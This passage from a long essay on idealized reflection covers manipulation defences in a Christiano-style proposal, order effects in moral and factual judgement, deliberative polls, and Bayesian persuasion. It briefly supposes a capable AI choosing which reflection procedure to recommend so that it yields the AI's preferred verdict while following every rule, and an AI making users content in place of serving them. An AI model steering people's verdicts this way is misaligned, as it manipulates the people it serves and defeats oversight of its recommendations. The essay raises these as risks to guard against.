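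Small errors can add up. If Ines had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of trusting the wrong version of herself, and never recovered from a mistake, her chance of getting through ten years without one would be less than 3 per cent. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as more or less inevitable, because in ordinary life, too, each day's choices help form the person who will choose the next day. That answers the objection that the procedure is worse than ordinary life, but it gives no assurance that either ends well, which they say is not at all clear.

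The 2021 proposal does not rely on small steps to protect Ines from manipulation, even though she would notice a sudden change in herself. In its example, a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. No day in those five years looks wrong, so daily approvals would not catch the manipulation.

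The proposed defence is that such influence is rare unless somebody has aimed for it. Suppose a viewer could watch any one of a thousand advertisements and has no strong preference among them beforehand. Afterwards, 999 of the thousand possible versions of the viewer think that a world full of paperclips would be bad, and one thinks it would be marvellous. If the 999 rate it −1 and the other rates it +1, the average is −0.998. An AI guided by this average won't help to make paperclips, even if nobody finds out how the one persuasive advertisement worked.

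This defence works well against an informer who pushes someone towards an unusual verdict, but much less well when the person's possible selves already disagree. If five of ten ordinary briefings led Ines to donate and five led her to refuse, an informer could pick either answer and the average would not favour the other.

Averaging can also wrongly discount a rare condition that lets people think well, as if it were a trick. In another of the appendix's examples, people remain sane only in air close to what they are used to, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad. An average over every possible atmosphere would mostly reflect the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let an argument override the average if it showed that one situation was closest to the conditions people are adapted to. A defender of a rare and difficult book could ask for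 a similar exception, but it is harder to say what would justify it.

The AI must also predict the effects of advertisements about as well as the marketer does, which they call plausible but far from certain. And it might find it easier to make its future users content than to serve them well. To remove that incentive, they would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making a world's inhabitants easy to please would not improve that world's score.

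### What the rules have to settle

For Ines, a complete procedure would have to settle at least the following.

| Rule | Some options for Ines | What the choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting person | Ines today, or Ines before a colleague died waiting for a kidney | The intuitions she brings and the arguments that move her |
| Sources | The hospital's leaflet, or donors' memoirs as well | Which facts and experiences she considers at all |
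| Order | The operation first, the waiting list first, or an order drawn by lot | Which principle she accepts before she meets its rival |
| Company | Alone, with her husband, or with ten strangers | Which objections she hears and whose approval she wants |
| Stopping rule | After four weeks, or once her opinion has stopped changing | Whether a passing mood counts, and whether she reaches a verdict |

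The verdict can depend on who starts the procedure, even when the procedure gives that person a lot of help. *Implementing our considered judgment* acknowledges that a four-year-old with access to the oracle would do no better than a first guess on questions of political economy, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. Adults can ask the oracle how to approach a question, and the essay expresses the hope that this is enough. If it isn't, adults may also not know what to ask, and may not realize it.

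Drawing the order by lot stops anyone from choosing it. In the original case, seven of Ines's ten briefings lead her to conclude that she should donate, so a fair draw among them gives her a 70 per cent chance of reaching that verdict. The rules are definite, and so is the result after the draw, but another draw could have reversed it. Running every order and averaging the results would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much each order counts.

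The stopping rule can affect the verdict as much as the reading list does. Suppose Ines is so undecided that her opinion each evening is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If her opinion on the fifth evening is the one that counts, she has an even chance of ending with "yes". But an informer who wants a "yes", and may end the process on any of the first five evenings, can get one about 97 per cent of the time without telling her anything.

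The people someone reflects with may matter most when the question is moral. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, an online post about an AI designed around a theory of ethics, suggests that people's basic norms fall far short of determining their moral views, and that much of the rest comes from their surroundings, especially the status games they are caught up in. If so, the ten strangers in Ines's group could influence her verdict as much as anything she reads. That might seem a reason to have her reflect alone, as in Christiano's 2012 design.

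### Reflecting with other people

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012 that solitary reflection is much less reliable than philosophers suppose, because people often don't know why they believe what they do and, when they stop to think, mostly find reasons for what they already believed. In one of the experiments he relied on, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left, but explained their choices by the knit and the workmanship.

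Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, grants Kornblith this evidence but denies that it discredits reflection in general. He argues partly that people can correct a belief without knowing what caused it. A detective who suspects the butler out of prejudice may review the evidence and see that it points to the butler's employer, without ever discovering the prejudice. Ines could likewise reconsider the case for donating without knowing that the order of her reading had influenced her. But unlike the detective, who has a fact to get right, she would still be judging the case with whatever intuitions the reading had left her.

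His main reply is that Kornblith's evidence concerns people thinking alone, who are poor critics of their own arguments but good critics of other people's. In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, researchers tricked participants into taking their own arguments for somebody else's, and more than half of those who were fooled rejected the arguments. In a well-known test of three questions with tempting wrong answers, 83 per cent of people working alone get at least one wrong. In groups of three or more, by the account Ambardekar cites, nobody gets any wrong, because somebody sees the right answer and convinces the others.

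He argues that groups do best when their members approach problems differently and disagree moderately, and when institutions such as peer review organise the criticism. In New Haven, Connecticut, for example, residents, police officers, engineers and accountants met to discuss muggings in one neighbourhood. The first idea was to post a police car at the dangerous corner, but after more discussion they settled on solar lamps for a bridge, which worked very well. When people disagree too strongly, discussion may only make them more entrenched.

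Most of these successes, though, are on questions where the group could find out whether it was right, such as whether it had solved a puzzle or whether the muggings had stopped. Ambardekar's moral examples are the British campaign against the slave trade and the debates that led India to outlaw untouchability, but he acknowledges that similar debates in the United States ended in civil war. He claims only that reflecting together does better than reflecting alone in a range of conditions. This is a good reason to include group reflection in a procedure, but two well-chosen groups might still bring Ines to different answers.

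### Polls and assemblies

Some public bodies already run procedures of this kind. In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll, which is meant to show what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample, then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend. Before the meeting, an advisory committee drawn from opposing sides reviews the briefing booklet until its members accept it as balanced. The participants talk in small groups under trained moderators, question experts who disagree, and then answer the original survey again.

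Having opponents check the booklet guards against selection effects, because each side will notice when its best points are missing. It works less well against omissions that suit both sides. An electricity company and an environmental group may agree on a list of four ways to generate power when neither wants to mention a fifth.

Opinions can change a lot during a deliberative poll. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls about future sources of power between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 per cent. These figures don't separate the effects of the booklet, the experts and the conversation.

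In an experiment reported in 2010, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin, Christian List and colleagues separated some of these influences. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, half the participants discussed the local airport and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. Halfway through, the researchers could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing, an obscure subject, but only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which people had argued over for years. This suggests that the details of a procedure matter most when participants haven't yet made up their minds.

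To learn whether the choice of experts changes the outcome, organisers would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different panel, both acceptable to the same committee. The New Haven experiment varied the topics people had discussed, not who informed them. The Texas polls are some evidence that the method can move different groups of customers in a similar direction, but the polls shared a design and so may share its biases.

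Citizens' assemblies take longer and usually end in recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In its final votes, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes asked different questions, so the similar percentages are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. They still suggest that the assembly had not moved its members' views far from those of the rest of the country, but not that members would have reached the same conclusion after hearing other experts.

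AI can now do part of the moderator's job. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system that helps small groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the whole group. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses those rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members criticise the winning draft, and the model revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred these statements to ones that human mediators had written, and the participants' views often moved closer together.

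The agreement is useful if a group has to act together. It is harder to interpret as evidence about what the group's members would conclude on reflection, because the system selects statements for their appeal to the group and the members then reflect on its wording. A mediator built to sharpen disagreements might have left the same people further apart. A procedure that includes such a system would also have to specify the exact model, since a routine update could change the verdicts.

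### Choosing the rules before the result

Suppose Ines completes her hospital's four-week programme for donors and decides to donate. Another hospital runs an equally careful six-week programme that begins with the cases of donors who suffered complications, and Ines would have refused if she had gone there. If both programmes are reasonable, it seems odd that what she really thinks should depend on which hospital is nearer her house.

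A defender of stipulated procedures can reply that Ines's hospital wrote its rules years before she enquired. The rules may have faults, but nobody chose them to get her to donate a kidney. Medical researchers register their methods before collecting data for a similar reason. Registration stops them from trying twenty methods and publishing the one that gave the answer they wanted, though it doesn't make the registered methods the best ones.

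The reply works only if those who choose the rules can't predict what the rules will produce. A capable AI might be able to work out V for Ines under both programmes. It could then recommend the one that leads to its preferred answer, announce the choice, and still follow every rule.

One precaution is to adopt the same rules for many people and questions at once, so that nobody can tailor them to Ines. A hospital short of kidneys could still prefer rules that make donors in general more willing. Another precaution is to have people with different interests list reasonable procedures and pick one by lot. As long as nobody has filled the list with procedures that favor one answer, this prevents anyone from steering her verdict by choosing the rules, but whoever writes the leaflet or moderates the discussion can still steer it while following them.

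Even when nobody has cheated, Ines's sister can ask why Ines should do what this particular programme led her to want. For a court or a parliament, the practical answer is that people have to stop arguing at some point and act on one decision, and they have reason to accept the result of a fair procedure even when they think it mistaken. The developers of an answerer have a similar need, because they can't mark its answers without settling on a standard. Ines is under no such pressure, because she can sit through the other hospital's programme too.

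If she had promised beforehand to abide by the programme's outcome, the result would have a little more authority, because she would have some reason to keep her word. But she could as easily have made the promise across the river. Her approval afterwards would add little to that authority, since people tend to approve of whatever procedure formed their present values.

Carlsmith describes a harder case in *On the limits of idealized values*. Galaxy Joe, his fully informed self, shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirrors and computes something that no human concept describes. The computation is probably not conscious. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but he can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has understood something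 precious or has turned into an alien. He still couldn't tell if he learned that the procedure had followed every rule.

In his view, people who must choose which idealized self to obey can also choose how far to obey it. Ines might trust the hospital's programme almost completely about the risks of surgery, where its answers can be right or wrong, but much less about what she owes to a stranger.

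## Whether order effects fade with training, expertise and reflection

If Ines attended both hospitals' programmes and reached the same decision whichever she took first, the choice between them would hardly matter. Someone who believes she has a single verdict should expect this, provided she has time to think and some practice with such questions, whereas someone who believes the path helps to create the verdict can accept that her decision might depend on the order, however careful she is. Psychologists have tested whether training, expertise and reflection weaken order effects, first on questions of fact and later on moral ones.

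### How a belief moves as evidence arrives

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which many later experiments set out to test. It describes a person who treats their current opinion as an anchor and moves it up or down with each new item. For someone who judges a claim step by step, the rule, which Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) restate in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, is

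C_new = C_old + w × s.

Here C is the person's belief in the claim, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the new item, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The weight w depends on what the person already believes:

- If the item counts against the claim, w = C_old.
- If the item counts in favour of it, w = 1 − C_old.

The full model also multiplies w by the person's sensitivity to evidence of that kind, where 1 is full sensitivity.

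The changing weight produces a contrast effect. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe it as a kind of surprise: the more firmly someone believes a claim, the more a given objection lowers their belief and the less a given piece of support raises it.

Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is 50% likely to be sound. A mechanic's praise has a strength of +0.6, and a report of rust −0.6. If the buyer is fully sensitive to the evidence, their belief changes as follows.

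| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, then rust | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Rust, then praise | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The buyer probably walks away in the first case and buys the car in the second. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the last item has the most influence. In a primacy effect, the first item has the most influence.

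The size of the gap does not depend on the buyer's starting belief. If that belief is C, the praise has strength x, and the objection has strength y, ignoring its sign, then the buyer ends at (C + (1 − C)x)(1 − y) when the praise comes first and at C(1 − y) + (1 − C(1 − y))x when the objection comes first. The second result is higher by xy, which here is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

When all the items point the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Each favourable item removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. An item of strength 0.6 leaves 40 per cent of it and an item of strength 0.3 leaves 70 per cent, so the two together leave 28 per cent in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people hear a few simple items and give only one judgement at the end, because the first item tends to become the anchor and the rest only adjust it. They also expected it in a long series,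 where people may tire and pay less attention to later items.

Under this rule, long reflection removes the effect of the order of early items, but not of the most recent ones. Suppose two buyers read the praise and the rust report in opposite orders, then read the same further items in the same order, each of strength 0.6 for or against. Each further item shrinks the gap between their beliefs to 40 per cent of its previous size, so after five the gap is below 0.004. But swapping a favourable and an unfavourable item at the end would still change a buyer's belief by 0.36, even after a thousand others. If favourable and unfavourable items keep alternating, the buyer's belief keeps swinging between about 0.71 and 0.29. Under the definition of the verdict function, this buyer has no verdict, because the sequence of opinions never settles.

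A reader who becomes less sensitive to new evidence will swing less but may keep a first impression. If both buyers' sensitivity drops to a tenth after the first two items, a gap of about 0.19 remains after ten more shared items. If sensitivity instead fell gradually, to a half at the second item, a third at the third, and so on, both the swings and the early gap would fade. Long reflection could therefore remove order effects in this model, but only if people lose sensitivity at a suitable rate.

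Recency can also arise when people give too little weight to what they already believed. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* examines people who do this but otherwise update in the Bayesian manner. They show recency because they discount all the earlier items further with each new one. Giving the wrong weight to the new evidence itself does not cause recency, so someone can overreact to every item and still reach the same conclusion in any order.

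### Practice on questions of fact

Recency appears in simple experiments. In one by Barnett and colleagues, two contestants each showed a judge one stick from a hidden set. One contestant was trying to prove that the sticks in the set averaged more than five inches, and the other that they averaged less. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence, the judges gave more weight to the second.

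Explaining the task does not seem to remove the effect. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, trained participants to understand the task as completely as possible and to assess each piece of evidence better. They still found significant recency when the evidence conflicted. Recency was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. But this distance also mattered when the items pointed the same way, which does not fit the model's prediction about consistent evidence.

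Practice with feedback has had mixed results. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students played a warship captain deciding whether an approaching plane was friendly. They got two clues, one at a time: whether the plane was on a commercial air route, and whether it identified itself as a commercial flight when the ship radioed a warning. After each of 50 planes, they learned whether they had judged correctly. When the clues conflicted, the plane was friendly half the time.

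The students learned most of these frequencies well. But when a questionnaire then described a plane that was off the route and claimed to be commercial, those who read the claim last rated the plane as friendlier. Practice also created an order effect of its own. The half who had always checked the route first in practice gave more hostile ratings than the others, whichever order the questionnaire used.

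Longer practice on the same kind of task removed the recency effect. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, trained 140 students on four blocks of 36 planes and tested them before training and after each block. Before training, the students rated a plane's friendliness at 41.9 out of 100 when the reassuring clue came first and 50.8 when it came last. The effect remained after the first block but was gone by the third. The earlier experiment stopped at 50 planes, which may be why it found no such improvement.

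Wang and colleagues think the students stopped overreacting to each clue because they became more confident in what they had learned. In two of the three groups, the students' ratings also moved significantly less between clues as training went on. Smaller changes make sense for someone who has seen 144 planes and knows how often each clue misleads. But someone who had merely stopped paying attention to objections would also show less recency, which would be less reassuring.

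The contrast with Tubbs and colleagues suggests that people lose order effects through repeated feedback on the right answers, rather than through an explanation of the task. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is correct, feedback works best on questions where there was least doubt that a single verdict exists. A captain can find out whether the plane was friendly, but nobody can tell Ines whether she was right about what she owed a stranger, though she may learn how her operation went.

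Professional experience does not reliably remove order effects even outside morality. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments. Experienced professionals were affected by the order of the information but not by their clients' preferences, while the reverse was true of inexperienced ones. However, *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* finds that ordinary probability theory, which does not allow for order effects, describes people's judgements better as they become familiar with a task.

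### A minority who overreact

An average order effect can hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) used a standard task in which participants work out which of two possible states is true. They received four signals, one at a time, and reported their belief after each. Each signal was correct 60 per cent of the time in some versions and 80 per cent in others. To test order, Sarnoff used sequences in which three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other, and varied the position of the odd one. If the two states start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the better-supported state a probability of about 69 per cent with the weaker signals and 94 per cent with the stronger ones, wherever the odd signal falls.

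Most participants showed almost no order effect. About a quarter to a third showed one, mainly because they overreacted to a last signal that conflicted with the others. Their belief in the better-supported state was between 25.3 and 56.9 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up favouring the wrong state. If belief drops by 40 points in a third of a group and doesn't change in the rest, the group average drops by about 13 points, which could easily be mistaken for a mild bias that everyone shares.

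One more signal after the odd one made a great difference to this minority, who gave much the same answers in all the sequences where the odd signal had come earlier. Sarnoff cites a similar result by Kieren and colleagues (2025), whose participants overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their original belief after the next one. This supports the view that order effects are errors, since people corrected them without help. But an informer who controls when the evidence ends could still end it just after the odd signal.

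Sarnoff also found a form of path dependence that was unrelated to order and affected nearly everyone. Participants sometimes reached a belief by going through the signals themselves, and sometimes the experimenter gave them the same number as a starting point. They then updated on one more signal. That signal should have moved both beliefs equally, because the number already contained all the relevant past information, but beliefs were more extreme when people had worked through the evidence, by as much as 15 points in some conditions. A summary may therefore leave a person with a different opinion than the full lessons would, even if it contains the same information. Hanson's advice to rely on a summary of what foreign schoolchildren learn assumes that a good summary can replace the lessons.

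### The runaway trolley in two orders

Experiments on moral judgment usually vary the order of whole cases instead of single facts, and most use versions of the runaway trolley problem. In the familiar version, someone can divert the trolley with a switch, and in another, the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. People mostly approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the person, although the same number of people die in both cases.

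In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011), Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noticed that order had changed opinions of the switch but hardly ever of the push. In a 2008 study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, for instance, 94 per cent of people found the switch acceptable if they judged it first, compared with 78 per cent if they judged it after the push. Just under half accepted the push in either order.

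To test this pattern, Wiegmann and colleagues gave 50 participants five cases that changed gradually from the push to the switch. Half saw the cases in that order and half in reverse. For each case, participants rated on a scale of 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. The switch scored 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, so most people approved of it in one order and disapproved in the other. The push scored 2.16 in both orders.

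Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 still disapproved when they reached the switch. But of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached the push. The small steps between cases probably made the effect stronger, because no single step gave people an obvious reason to change their minds.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify forbidding something but not to justify allowing it. Someone who rejects the push may therefore settle on the principle that nobody may kill an innocent person and then apply it to the switch, while someone who approves of the switch may form no principle. Alternatively, the push may provoke an emotion so strong that earlier cases don't change the verdict on it, and that emotion may then affect verdicts on later cases. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

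When people judge the push before the switch, they seem to follow Gold and List's modus ponens rule, with an early commitment overriding a later inclination. When the switch comes first, the same rule implies that someone who diverts the trolley because five lives matter more than one should then approve of the push, but most people don't. An informer could therefore make a reader doubt the switch by describing the push first, but could not easily make the push acceptable by describing the switch first. For most of these participants, disapproval of the push would belong to the core that both orders share.

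This is a primacy effect, whereas the experiments with planes and signals mostly found recency. No single correction, such as always giving more attention to early information, would remove both.

### Whether philosophers do better

Students who have just learned about the trolley problem may not have thought about it enough to have a settled view. Philosophers have often said that experiments on the public therefore show little about trained judgement, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. A 2010 study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues gave reason to think this defence might succeed. It found that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers.

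The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the defence in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), comparing professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. They used trolley cases, pairs of cases that contrast a harmful act with a harmful omission, and pairs in which the same careless conduct kills someone in one case but, by luck, not in the other. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

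The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. It can explain why the push is worse than the switch. Among philosophers who judged the switch first, 62 per cent later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who judged the push first. The philosophers seem to have chosen a principle to fit the judgements they had just made.

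Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case. Half also judged the push, and the rest judged the "drop", in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

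Half of the participants also received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants.

On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about six-tenths of the typical spread in the ratings (Cohen's d = 0.62). The push scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, a much smaller effect (d = 0.18). Order therefore has a small effect on the push too, though Wiegmann and colleagues, with 25 people in each group, could easily have missed a difference of this size.

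| Study | Measure | Switch first | Push or drop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Philosophers who rated the two cases as equally bad | 54% | 73% |
| 2012 | Philosophers who endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2015 | All participants who rated push and switch as equally bad | 24% | 45% |
| 2015 | All participants who rated drop and switch as equally bad | 46% | 70% |
| 2015 | Ethics professors who rated the two cases as equally bad | 26% | 56% |
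| 2015 | Other philosophers who rated the two cases as equally bad | 42% | 52% |
| 2015 | Philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |

The instructions to reflect changed people's opinions. Those who received them were less likely to rate the two cases as equally bad (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the others), perhaps because they noticed more differences between the cases. But reflection did not make the order effect detectably smaller, for philosophers or for anyone else. The study was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a fairly small reduction.

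No kind of expertise clearly reduced order effects either. Philosophers who were familiar with the cases, called themselves experts on them, or said their opinion had been stable beforehand showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers did. The effect looks even larger among professors who specialise in ethics, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be chance. The study also included the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident. Across the two, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the first problem they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent when it was worded in terms of lives saved. The gap was slightly narrower among other academics.

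In 2015, unlike in 2012, the order of the trolley cases made no significant difference to how many philosophers endorsed double effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of the philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. They did find a related effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the drop, 32 per cent said it was better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen the push. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' general principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes their quick ratings, and principles are closer to what philosophers mean by a considered verdict.

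### Two objections and Schwitzgebel's answers

Two critiques in the philosophy journal *Synthese* questioned what these experiments show. One, by Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, distinguishes order effects from learning along the way. Most studies ask for a judgement immediately after each case, so someone who judges the switch case second has already thought about the push case and may reasonably have changed their mind because of it. A strict test would show everyone all the cases before asking for any judgements.

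The two groups had considered different items when they rated the trolley switch, so their ratings could differ for the same reason that a tenant's opinion of a flat changes after they learn it is damp.

Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn anything from such familiar cases in a few minutes. He added that the question about double effect meets Horne and Livengood's standard because it came after all the cases. The argument from familiarity is persuasive when applied to philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years. The argument about double effect relies on the 2012 result, which the 2015 study did not reproduce.

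Horne and Livengood also observe that perception is subject to order effects, yet nobody concludes from this that people should stop trusting their eyes. Schwitzgebel agreed that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. He estimated that order had shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 per cent in the kinds of cases he and Cushman had tested.

Regina Rini begins her critique by noting that people can remember their settled opinions. If somebody asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether people ought to give to the poor, he would remember the answer he has always given rather than work out a new one, and the previous question would make no difference. Philosophers know trolley cases well, so Rini asks why they didn't remember their answers too. Some may never have formed an opinion about the cases, and others may have opinions that change from one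 occasion to the next. Rini argues that neither would threaten philosophy, provided these philosophers are not the ones who rely on their intuitions in their work.

Schwitzgebel thinks that many philosophers' opinions are unstable and that they don't realise it. In the 2015 study, 40 per cent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect, but order affected them as much as it affected the others. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to describe a professional opinion as unstable, so a better test would focus on philosophers who use a particular intuition in their arguments. Schwitzgebel does expect the leading writers on the trolley problem to have stable opinions, but he has no data to show it.

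The share of people who rated the push and the switch as equally bad was 24 per cent in one order and 45 per cent in the other. If the two groups were alike, order must have changed the answers of at least 21 per cent of people, but it need not have changed anyone else's, so most people's answers may be stable. Some people may have a single verdict on a question while others have none yet.

Later research has not supported the expertise defence. According to the Daily Nous post, the defence mainly delayed the problem for philosophers who don't do experiments. In 2020, Wiegmann and colleagues also found that irrelevant features of how a problem is presented sway professional philosophers. But the same two researchers who ran the 2012 experiment also ran its closest replication, and Schwitzgebel himself wanted matching results from several laboratories before anyone drew firm conclusions.

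### What a longer experiment would need

The order effects in these moral experiments come from reading a few paragraphs, and participants reflect for only a minute or two. The results show that people with doctorates can still be susceptible to order effects after a short pause. They are weak evidence about what happens over months, when a person can reread the material, argue with friends and notice that their answer has changed.

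Horne and Livengood doubt that one pair of trolley cases has a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He thinks order pushes people one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. If so, a person may have a settled opinion that each day's reading disturbs slightly, and averaging many answers would reveal it. Or the person may have no settled opinion, and the average would only summarize their moods. A single session cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also cannot show whether an order effect that fades on its own might have lasted if the person had acted on it, for example by publishing an article or signing a consent form.

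To find out whether order effects fade, researchers would have to give two groups the same material, perhaps a dozen books and conversations over six months, in different orders assigned at random. They would ask for verdicts only after everybody had finished, which would answer Horne and Livengood's objection, and ask again after a month and after a year. If the groups' verdicts converged, that would support the view that order effects are errors. A gap that stayed the same size would be much harder to dismiss as an error. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* applies a similar idea to causal judgement over long timeframes. Such studies usually make the supposed cause raise the chance of the effect in one half of the experience and lower it in the other, so that it makes no difference on average. If the final judgement leans one way, that shows which half had more influence.

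A longer experiment would also have to measure how often people change their answers without reading anything new. If a quarter of them give a different answer a month later, a small gap between the two orders might be part of the same instability. Researchers could measure this by asking some people the same question several times, although those people may remember and repeat their first answer.

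Researchers should be able to check the answers to some of the questions but not others. Participants practising the warship task were told the right answer after every plane, so the task can't show what practice alone would do for a moral question. At the end, it would be useful to tell some participants how people who read the books in the other order answered, and to let them compare their reasons. The original difference would look more like a mistake if they then agreed on a correction, and more like two verdicts if each group understood the other perfectly and kept its own view.

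To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two orders, when opinion is about evenly divided, such an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to finish. To detect a difference of five points, it would need almost 1,600 per group. Dropouts could also distort the result. If an early book in one order annoys altruists into dropping out, the two groups will differ at the end even if nobody has changed their mind.

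The hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment is how reading one item affects what a person chooses to read next. A fixed reading list removes that choice. A reader who likes the Stoics will look for more of them and may never read the hedonists, so early reading could have a larger effect in ordinary life than in an experiment with a fixed list. To measure this, researchers could assign people a random first book, let them choose the rest, and compare them with others who had to read everything. If the first book had a lasting effect only on those who chose for themselves, the cause would be the selection it led to, not the order itself, and a complete briefing might remove the effect.

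## How far an informer can steer a verdict with true statements

A complete briefing might undo the influence of the first book a person reads, but whoever prepares the briefing may prefer one verdict to another. Forbidding this informer to lie helps less than one might expect, even if the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the informer wants.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30 per cent, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation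 and why. She updates her opinion by conditioning, so the order and wording of the report make no difference to her.

If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and also for some fraction f of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test is positive for 30 + 70f of them, and

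P(guilty | positive) = 30 / (30 + 70f).

Raising f adds convictions until this probability drops below 0.5, which happens once 70f is more than 30. The prosecutor therefore does best with f = 3/7. The test is then positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

She has not made a mistake. A positive result leaves her at 50 per cent and a negative result leaves her certain of innocence, so her average belief is

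0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3,

which is where she started. No honest investigation can change the average belief of someone who updates by conditioning. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, because for any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3, some investigation would produce it. If a person starts at probability μ and says "yes" only at a higher probability t, an informer can get a "yes" at most μ/t of the time. For this judge that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If she required 90 per cent certainty, it would be a third. Running several investigations in a row wouldn't get round the limit, since together they amount to one longer investigation.

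The judge doesn't benefit from the evidence either. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right about 70 defendants in 100. After the prosecutor's test, she acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, which is again 70 correct verdicts.

The prosecutor can gain by steering the judge because her verdict depends on whether her confidence in the defendant's guilt passes a threshold. If he were paid in proportion to that confidence, steering her would gain him nothing on average. Many of the questions people reflect on also require a choice between two options. Ines, for example, must either donate a kidney or keep it.

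Someone who believes in a single reflective verdict can reply that the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants if she had all the facts. On this view, the prosecutor has changed what she concludes now, not what she would conclude on reflection. That is correct, but it protects the judge only if someone other than the prosecutor can order the remaining tests.

### Leaving true facts out

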